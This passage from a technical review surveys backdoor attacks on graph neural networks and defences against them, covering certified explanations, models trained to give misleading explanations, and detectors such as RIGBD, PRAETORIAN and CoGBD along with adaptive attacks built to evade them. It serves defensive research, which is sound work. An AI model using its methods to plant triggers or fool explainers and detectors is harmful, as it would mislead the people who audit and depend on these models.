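The guarantee depends on the hash function. Changing one edge of the input affects only the group to which that edge belongs, so it changes at most one of the $T$ graphs. A changed graph can take one vote from the winner and give it to a rival, which narrows the gap by two. Ignoring ties, $M$ changed edges therefore cannot alter the label, and at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ explanatory edges must survive, as long as

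$$M < \frac{\min(n_y - n_b,\; n_l - n_h)}{2}$$

Here $n_y$ and $n_b$ are the votes for the winning label and the runner-up. The other two numbers are the votes for $l$, the explanatory edge ranked $\lambda$-th, and for $h$, the rival edge that would have to overtake it. The rivals include edges that an attacker could add. If the labels have 50 and 20 votes and the two edges have 40 and 25, the guarantee covers up to seven changed edges.

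On synthetic graphs that contain a "house" motif, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five correct edges would stay in the explanation after an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes. That margin is useful because a trigger that connects every pair among four nodes has only six edges. But the explanation could still lose three of the five correct edges, too many for a defender who wants to delete a trigger.

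XGNNCert did much better against an actual attack than in this worst case. When the attacker changed two edges, 0% to 7% of XGNNCert's explanatory edges changed across five datasets, compared with 48% to 84% of V-InfoR's.

The guarantee covers stability, and a stable explanation can still be wrong. With PGExplainer as the base explainer, the share of correct edges in XGNNCert's explanations was 0.73 on the house graphs, close to the 0.74 for PGExplainer alone. On FC, a set of real molecules, the share was 0.37, compared with 0.53 for PGExplainer alone. XGNNCert also has to run the explainer on all 70 graphs, although a defender can do this in parallel.

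The certificate does not cover poisoned training data. It compares two versions of one graph under the same trained model, whereas poisoning changes the model. It also guarantees a similar explanation only when the label stays the same, and a successful trigger changes the label.

The vote might still offer some protection against a backdoor. The inequality holds for any fixed classifier, including a backdoored one, so a trigger that changed fewer edges than the certified number could not alter the voted label. The guarantee would not cover triggers that change node features or add nodes. Li, Pang and colleagues did not test a backdoored model, whose votes might be too close to give a useful guarantee.

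Certified defences against backdoors in image models give some reason for caution. Downer and colleagues cite one defence with a certified accuracy of at most 23%, and another with a certified accuracy of zero for moderate to large triggers.

### An attacker who supplies the model

In all the backdoor attacks on XGBD and the seven-metric detector, the attacker supplies data and the defender trains the model. The attacker may train a substitute model to design a trigger, as in the adaptive attack, but cannot choose the weights that the explainer examines. Someone who distributes a finished model controls those weights and can train the model to predict accurately while producing misleading explanations.

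*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* cites work on image models that preceded the graph studies. In that work, from 2019 to 2021, small changes to an image drastically changed the explanation but left the prediction intact. These changes are to the input, so an attacker can make them without supplying the model.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious supplier can misuse self-explainable GNNs. In these models, an extractor picks a subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from it, so the subgraph is supposed to explain the prediction.

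One of their datasets shows how this can fail. Each graph contains many red and blue nodes, and the label depends on which colour is more common. Each graph also has one green node and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then return the green node for one label and the violet node for the other. The classifier then predicts the correct label from the colour of the returned node, even though the explanation contains none of the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

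Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of self-explainable GNN on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations for their predictions. They chose one such explanation for each label and rewarded the extractor for returning it. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model's explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 above 92%. GSAT's accuracy on MUTAG fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%. The method also worked on MNISTsp, which represents images of handwritten digits as graphs. The models returned pieces of the background as explanations and still recognised the digits.

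They then checked whether existing measures would reject these explanations. The table gives the percentage rejected as a range across the three kinds of model. SST2P is a dataset of sentences represented as graphs.

| Measure | Red and blue nodes | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Infidelity | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Replacing the rest of the graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
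| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST, the paper's own measure, combines several ways of changing the part of the graph outside the explanation. It was the most reliable of the four measures, but it still missed about half of the false explanations on two datasets.

The poor results for fidelity and infidelity on MUTAG show that an attacker can train a model to give irrelevant explanations that pass both parts of ES fairly often. Azzolin and colleagues found that such explanations can also arise without an attacker. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) had already reported that self-explainable designs do not guarantee faithful explanations and that common measures of faithfulness have no natural reference value.

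The result does not directly apply to the detectors in this field. In a self-explainable GNN, the attacker controls the extractor, whereas Jiang and Li's defender applies a separate explainer to the model. The 2026 experiments also did not involve backdoors. No one appears to have published a test of a backdoored GNN trained to mislead a separate explainer such as GNNExplainer.

Such an attack is plausible because explainers and fidelity scores run the model on fragments of graphs. Fragments rarely occur in ordinary use, so a supplier could change how the model responds to them without affecting its accuracy. A defender who trains the model, as XGBD requires, avoids this risk. Jiang and Li's detector and GCLEANER are more exposed when the defender has downloaded a trained model.

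### Whether an effective trigger can stay hidden

A trigger has to affect the prediction or the attack fails. From this one can argue that no working trigger can hide from every faithful explainer. Let $G$ be the original graph, $G_T$ the same graph with the trigger added, and $y_t$ the target label. Removing the trigger gives back $G$, so the trigger's fidelity is

$$f(G_T)_{y_t} - f(G)_{y_t}$$

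If the trigger raises the probability of the target label from 0.05 to 0.98, its fidelity is 0.93. The attacker could aim for only 0.55, which would be enough to change the label in a two-class task. The fidelity would then be 0.50, still a large effect for a small subgraph.

Integrated gradients leads to the same conclusion if the baseline is the original graph. Only the trigger edges differ between $G$ and $G_T$, so they receive all of the attribution, which totals 0.93 and averages 0.155 for each of the six edges.

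The defender, however, does not have the original graph. If the baseline is an empty graph instead, the attribution is split among all the edges, with no guarantee of how much the trigger receives. The average attribution per trigger edge also shrinks as the trigger grows, to about 0.012 for a trigger of 80 edges.

The calculation also assumes that the trigger only adds edges. The sparsest random triggers that Downer and colleagues tested have almost no edges, so their influence comes mainly from edges that the attacker deleted. An explainer that scores only existing edges cannot mark the deleted ones, but one that can also propose new edges might find them. *ATEX-CF* (2026) builds counterfactual explanations from both edge additions and deletions, using techniques from attacks on GNNs, but it was designed to improve explanations rather than to detect triggers.

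Even for added edges, the argument applies only to a faithful explainer, and practical explainers such as GNNExplainer and SubgraphX approximate a subgraph's influence with a limited search. GEAttack exploits this kind of approximation. On Cora, the edges it added changed every prediction but still ranked about as low as random edges. However, the attacker could add several edges to each node, so some may have been unnecessary, and a low rank would be correct for those.

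In small graphs, a defender could avoid the approximation by testing every candidate. A MUTAG molecule with 18 atoms has 3,060 sets of four atoms, and a computer can run the model with each set removed in turn. For a 12-node trigger in an average PROTEINS graph, there are about 3.9 billion sets. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (ICML 2025) similarly argues that certain formally defined explanations are informative but intractable to find, and that they can be too large to be useful.

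Even an exact search would not distinguish a trigger from a natural motif such as an NO₂ group, which can have just as much influence.

The adaptive attack's results are consistent with both sides of this argument. Its triggers kept their ASR while the detector's F1 fell, so the attack could lower the mask weights without weakening the trigger. But the detector still beat the trivial rule, partly by using signs of influence that the attacker had not tried to suppress. The PRAETORIAN defence builds on this argument by measuring a trigger's influence without an explainer.

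## Defences that measure a trigger's influence without an explainer

If a trigger has to change the prediction, a defender can remove parts of the graph and see which predictions change, without using an explainer. RIGBD and PRAETORIAN both do this to protect node classifiers against attackers who attach a few trigger nodes to each victim (a node the attacker wants misclassified). The defence CoGBD compares each node's features with those of its neighbours, so it can also find triggers that add no nodes or edges.

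### Random edge dropping

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, presented at ICLR 2025, introduced RIGBD. The method trains a model on the suspect graph, drops edges at random and records how much each node's prediction varies. It treats the nodes whose predictions vary most as victims and uses them to identify the target label. It then trains a model to resist the trigger.

Suppose a biology paper cites four other biology papers, and a fifth edge connects it to a trigger that makes the model predict "physics". If RIGBD drops half the edges in each of 20 runs, the trigger's edge is missing in about ten of them, and in those runs the label switches back to "biology". An ordinary paper with five biology neighbours keeps its label in nearly every run. Each run tests edges throughout the graph at once, whereas removing edges one by one would take more than a million runs on OGB-arxiv.

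The test is weaker when a trigger has several connections to its victim. With three edges, only one run in eight removes them all, and any remaining edge may preserve the target label. Fidelity has the same weakness when a graph contains two copies of a trigger.

Published results for RIGBD disagree widely. The table shows the ASR (in percent) that remained after RIGBD defended against DPGBA, the attack whose triggers resemble clean data. The figures come from three papers: Sui and colleagues' DMGNN paper; *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, which introduced CoGBD in May 2026; and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced PRAETORIAN the same month.

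| Dataset | DMGNN paper | CoGBD paper | PRAETORIAN paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 12.3 | 12.4 | 75.5 |
| Pubmed | 11.8 | 1.6 | 95.9 |
| Flickr | 12.8 | 9.8 | 85.7 |
| OGB-arxiv | 11.4 | 0.02 | 61.5 |

Yang and colleagues attribute their poor results to RIGBD's sensitivity to the attack's settings. When they reduced the number of UGBA's victims from 40 to 10 and changed a pruning threshold, the remaining ASR rose from 0.4% to 92.4%. But the two 2026 papers used the same number of victims on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, and three-node triggers throughout, so neither the number of victims nor the trigger size explains the gap on those two datasets.

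They also suggest that dense triggers leave too many working edges behind, but RIGBD did better on OGB-arxiv, where DPGBA used three connecting edges, than on Cora, where DPGBA used one. Until someone finds the cause, a large lead over RIGBD in any one paper is weak evidence for the method that beat it.

### The two scores in PRAETORIAN

PRAETORIAN is based on Yang and colleagues' claim that a backdoor is effective only if the trigger contributes enough signal to override the victim's other neighbours. They argue that an attacker can achieve this with either a few very influential nodes or the combined influence of many nodes, and PRAETORIAN has a score for each case.

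External influence measures how much a node affects its neighbours. PRAETORIAN masks the node's features, runs the classifier again and compares the neighbours' predictions before and after:

$$S_{ext}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \Big(\text{KL}(Y_j \,\|\, \bar{Y}_j) + \text{JS}(Y_j \,\|\, \bar{Y}_j)\Big)$$

Here $Y_j$ and $\bar{Y}_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after masking, and KL and JS are standard measures of the difference between probability distributions. In a task with two labels, a neighbour whose target-label probability falls from 0.98 to 0.10 contributes 2.64, while one whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85 contributes 0.01.

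Internal correlation measures how easily a second network can reconstruct a node's features from the nodes around it. This network, a masked autoencoder, learns by hiding the features of 10% of the nodes and trying to fill them in. The score is the inverse of the reconstruction loss:

$$S_{int}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1 - \cos(x_i, x_i')\big)^3}$$

where $x_i$ is the true feature vector and $x_i'$ the reconstruction. A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000. Trigger nodes should score high because the attacker repeats an easily learned pattern throughout the training graph.

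PRAETORIAN then turns the scores into a list of suspects and a repaired model:

1. It adds the two scores, giving more weight to whichever one finds more suspects when used alone.
2. It spreads the combined scores along edges, so that a suspicious trigger node raises the score of the victim attached to it.
3. It checks whether the labelled nodes separate into a large low-scoring group and a small high-scoring one. If they do not, it stops and returns the ordinary model.
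4. If they do, it places the cut-off at the widest gap among the top 10% of scores. It keeps a label as a possible target only if at least five nodes above the cut-off have that label.
5. It searches around the suspected victims for trigger nodes.
6. It trains a new classifier on the remaining nodes, while also training it not to predict the target label for the suspects.

### What the claimed necessity assumes

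Yang and colleagues support the two scores with a theorem. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in the victim's raw class scores when the attacker adds only part $S$ of the trigger. For a trigger with two nodes, $a$ and $b$, the total change splits into

$$\Delta(ab) = \underbrace{\Delta(a) + \Delta(b)}_{EI} + \underbrace{\Delta(ab) - \Delta(a) - \Delta(b)}_{IC}$$

$EI$ is the sum of the nodes' separate effects, and $IC$ is the effect they have only in combination. The effect of a larger trigger splits in the same way. By the theorem, if the total change has a size of at least $\Theta$, then $EI$ or $IC$ has a size of at least $\Theta/2$.

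This is true of any way of splitting the change into two parts, because two parts smaller than $\Theta/2$ cannot add up to $\Theta$. The claim that a trigger cannot escape detection therefore depends on three assumptions that the theorem does not prove.

One assumption is that a successful trigger causes a change large enough to detect. Yang and colleagues take this from the RIGBD paper and say only that it "typically" holds. It may not hold for a node that the model can barely assign to one of two classes, since a small change may be enough to switch the prediction.

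PRAETORIAN measures a trigger's influence in the training graph, so it also depends on that influence being visible there. At test time, a trigger must change the predicted label of a node from another class. In a clean-label attack, however, the training nodes that carry the trigger already belong to the target class, so removing the trigger may barely affect their predictions.

The last is that the two scores track $EI$ and $IC$. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they are only proxies, because an exact calculation would have to test every subset of the trigger. Two invented examples show how far the proxies can diverge from the theory:

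- Forty trigger nodes each add 0.1 to the target label's score, independently of one another. $EI$ is 4 and $IC$ is zero, so the theorem holds, but masking any one node changes the score by only 0.1.
- Either of two trigger nodes adds 4 on its own, and both together also add 4. $EI$ is 8 and $IC$ is -4, but masking one node changes nothing because the other still works.

Internal correlation might still find both triggers if their features follow a repeated pattern. But this score does not use the classifier, so it cannot measure influence on a prediction. An attacker could in principle make the features hard to reconstruct while keeping their combined effect.

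### Detection and repair results

Yang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv against four attacks: random subgraphs, the Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA), UGBA and DPGBA. Across the 16 combinations, the average ASR was 85.0% without a defence and 0.55% with PRAETORIAN. With the defence, clean accuracy averaged 0.62 points below that of a model trained on clean data. The largest loss was 6.7 points, for GTA on Cora, where the undefended model lost more. The results are averages over five runs, with no measure of spread.

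PRAETORIAN found 95% of the victims and 91% of the trigger nodes. About 99% of the nodes it flagged in each group were correct. Ablations show that neither score could have achieved these results alone. The table gives the remaining ASR in percent, and its averages for the single scores are simple means of the published results.

| Test | Both scores | Internal correlation only | External influence only |
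|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 0.55 | 16.3 | 25.2 |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.00 | 96.0 | 0.01 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.05 | 0.2 | 99.1 |
| DPGBA, Pubmed | 2.2 | 3.7 | 88.1 |

External influence directly tests whether a node matters to a prediction, yet it did worse on average than the score that ignores the classifier. Yang and colleagues attribute its failures on DPGBA to dense triggers, which keep working when one node is masked. This is the redundancy problem from the second example above.

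Deleting the nodes PRAETORIAN had found and retraining normally was also not enough, as the average ASR was still 66%. Some of this may come from the poisoned nodes it missed. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* gives another reason: DPGBA's triggers imitate the surroundings of the target class so well that even a model trained on a cleaned graph may respond to them. A defender who uses any detector only to delete suspicious data could face the same problem.

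### Attacks designed to evade PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues built five kinds of adaptive attack. Two of them exploited the gaps in the theory with some success.

One attack uses a single trigger node, which leaves no internal pattern, and victims that already belong to the target class. With ten victims on Cora, the DPGBA version of this attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.7% without a defence and 18.1% with PRAETORIAN, which found only 26% of the trigger nodes. Using more victims made the trigger easier to find, and with 40 victims the ASR with PRAETORIAN was 0.4%.

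The other attack adds strong random noise to the trigger features, so that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct them, and spreads the influence over many nodes. It could reach an ASR of 80% or more despite PRAETORIAN, but only with many victims or very large triggers. On Cora, this lowered clean accuracy by at least 10%. Yang and colleagues present this loss as a general consequence of evasion, but on Pubmed it was only about 2%. They argue that counting each node's neighbours would reveal such large insertions. That is plausible for a trigger of 50 nodes, since the average Pubmed node has fewer than five neighbours, but less clear for an attack that relies on more victims.

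A third attack trained its triggers against a full copy of PRAETORIAN's detection model. The defence cut the attack success rate from 98.1% to zero. But clean accuracy was 68.1%, compared with about 84% for a model trained on clean data, so an attacker who only wanted to make the classifier less useful would have succeeded.

The remaining attacks either used weaker triggers in training than in testing or targeted several labels at once. PRAETORIAN held their attack success rate to 2.2% or less. As with the adaptive attack on the seven-metric detector, the defenders designed all of these tests themselves.

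### Triggers in node features

SPEAR, the attack that changes only node features, leaves no trigger edge for RIGBD to drop. It alters 2% of a victim's features, or at least five, which is about 29 words on Cora. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* looks for the mismatch that this creates between a node and its surroundings. It defines feature-based homophily as

$$\mathcal{H}_{feat}(v) = \text{sim}\big(x_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

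which is the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. A biology paper with a few added physics words would match its biology neighbours less well. The table compares clean nodes with SPEAR's victims and gives the ASR in percent that remained after two defences.

| Dataset | Homophily, clean nodes | Homophily, SPEAR victims | ASR, RIGBD | ASR, CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
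| Cora | 0.176 | 0.121 | 62.3 | 0.0 |
| Pubmed | 0.264 | 0.089 | 90.0 | 7.3 |
| Flickr | 0.320 | 0.310 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.814 | 0.085 | 96.6 | 0.0 |

CoGBD trains an autoencoder to reconstruct each node's features and those of its neighbourhood, then flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and trains the classifier to be less confident in the labels of suspected victims. Its use of reconstruction error instead of a direct threshold on homophily probably explains how it could stop SPEAR on Flickr, where the average homophily of clean and poisoned nodes was almost the same.

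Flagging a fixed 3% of training nodes produces many false alarms. On OGB-arxiv, CoGBD flagged about 4,060 nodes, including all 565 of SPEAR's victim nodes, so only about 14% of the flagged nodes were poisoned. CoGBD reduces the harm from false alarms by giving flagged nodes different weights in training, and clean accuracy did not fall.

The paper also includes a theorem that any effective backdoor lowers the average homophily of poisoned nodes. An attacker might still avoid much of the drop by choosing victims whose neighbours already resemble the target class. The main experiments cannot show whether this would work, because all four attacks predate CoGBD.

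CoGBD treats nodes that are hard to reconstruct as suspicious, while PRAETORIAN does the same for nodes that are easy to reconstruct once hidden. Both can work on subgraph triggers, since a trigger node may look unlike its neighbours and still follow a pattern that occurs hundreds of times in the network's training data. But SPEAR's victim nodes match their neighbours poorly, so PRAETORIAN might give them low internal-correlation scores. Its external score would not help much either, because PRAETORIAN computes it by masking a node and measuring the effect on the neighbours, whereas SPEAR's trigger acts on the node that contains it. Yang and colleagues did not test SPEAR.

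GNNExplainer, GraphLIME and integrated gradients can score node features, so they could reveal a feature trigger. PGExplainer, SubgraphX and D4Explainer do not score features. In a recall test by Xu, Abad and Picek, GNNExplainer usually found more than half of the trigger features, which is the best evidence that a feature mask would help.

The published detectors would need new rules to use such a mask. Jiang and Li's ES is zero if a feature trigger gives the target label a probability of 0.97 both when only the marked edges are kept and when they are removed.

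### CP-GBA and the missing comparison

A trigger can also defeat RIGBD while using ordinary nodes and edges. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) presents CP-GBA, an attack meant to work whether the victim trains the model with supervised learning, contrastive learning (which compares altered copies of a graph without using labels) or prompt learning (which adapts a pre-trained model by adding learned inputs). CP-GBA starts from real subgraphs around nodes of the target class and optimises a small set of them as triggers.

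Averaged over the three kinds of training, CP-GBA's ASR was 92% to 96% without a defence and 88% to 91% with RIGBD. DPGBA's ASR with RIGBD was 22% to 60% in the same tests. These averages include some very weak models, such as the prompt-learning models on Cora, which classified only about 34% of clean nodes correctly. Liu and Li do not report how many victims RIGBD found, so the failure could be in either its detection or its retraining.

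None of these papers tested an explainer-based detector. Liu and Li used RIGBD, edge pruning, outlier detection and two robust GNN designs. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* compared CoGBD with a similar set, plus a method from image classification and one that adds random noise. Yang and colleagues left out defences for graph classifiers because those look for poisoned graphs instead of poisoned nodes. There are no published results for PRAETORIAN or CoGBD against CP-GBA.

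Sui and colleagues' test of DMGNN against RIGBD comes closest to a direct comparison. DMGNN performed better, but its lead is hard to interpret because the results for RIGBD conflict.

### What each approach needs and shows

The other detectors' scores cannot be compared directly. ES, XGBD and the seven-metric detector classify whole graphs as clean or poisoned, and their papers mostly report F1 or AUC. RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD repair node classifiers, and their papers mostly report the ASR that remains after repair. The methods' requirements and outputs are easier to compare.

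| Method | Task | What the defender needs | What an analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES | Graphs | A trained model and clean graphs | The edges behind one prediction |
| XGBD | Graphs | The training set | A small subgraph of each flagged graph |
| Seven-metric detector | Graphs | The training set and clean graphs | A subgraph and seven measurements |
| RIGBD | Nodes | The training graph | Suspected victims |
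| PRAETORIAN | Nodes | The training graph | Suspected victims and trigger nodes, with two scores |
| CoGBD | Nodes | The training graph | The 3% of nodes that fit their surroundings worst |

An advantage of ES is that it can check a model someone else trained. *GraphProt* (2025), a black-box defence for graph classifiers, describes reliance on extra explainability tools as a drawback of earlier defences. Under strict privacy rules, a defender may not have the access these tools require.

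Direct tests are much faster on large graphs. PRAETORIAN took 26 minutes to compute its scores on OGB-arxiv and needed at most 10.7 GB of GPU memory. GNNExplainer took about six seconds per molecule in the XGBD tests. At that rate, explaining all of the roughly 135,000 training nodes in OGB-arxiv would take more than nine days on one machine, although the two tests used different hardware and graphs.

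External influence is close to fidelity, since both measure the change when something is removed. But PRAETORIAN tests every candidate node, whereas GNNExplainer must search for the important edges, and an attacker can mislead that search. Testing nodes one at a time, however, misses groups of redundant nodes, which an explainer that scores whole subgraphs might catch.

The direct tests, like the explainers, can also mistake natural motifs for triggers. Yang and colleagues warn that PRAETORIAN may flag hubs and members of unusual minorities because these nodes have a large influence for legitimate reasons. An analyst cannot tell such a node from a trigger from a high score alone.

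Running an explainer on only the flagged nodes could help with that decision. At six seconds each, explaining 565 suspected victims would take just under an hour. The analyst could then check whether many of these nodes depend on the same few nodes or words, which would be more suspicious than a high score on a single hub.
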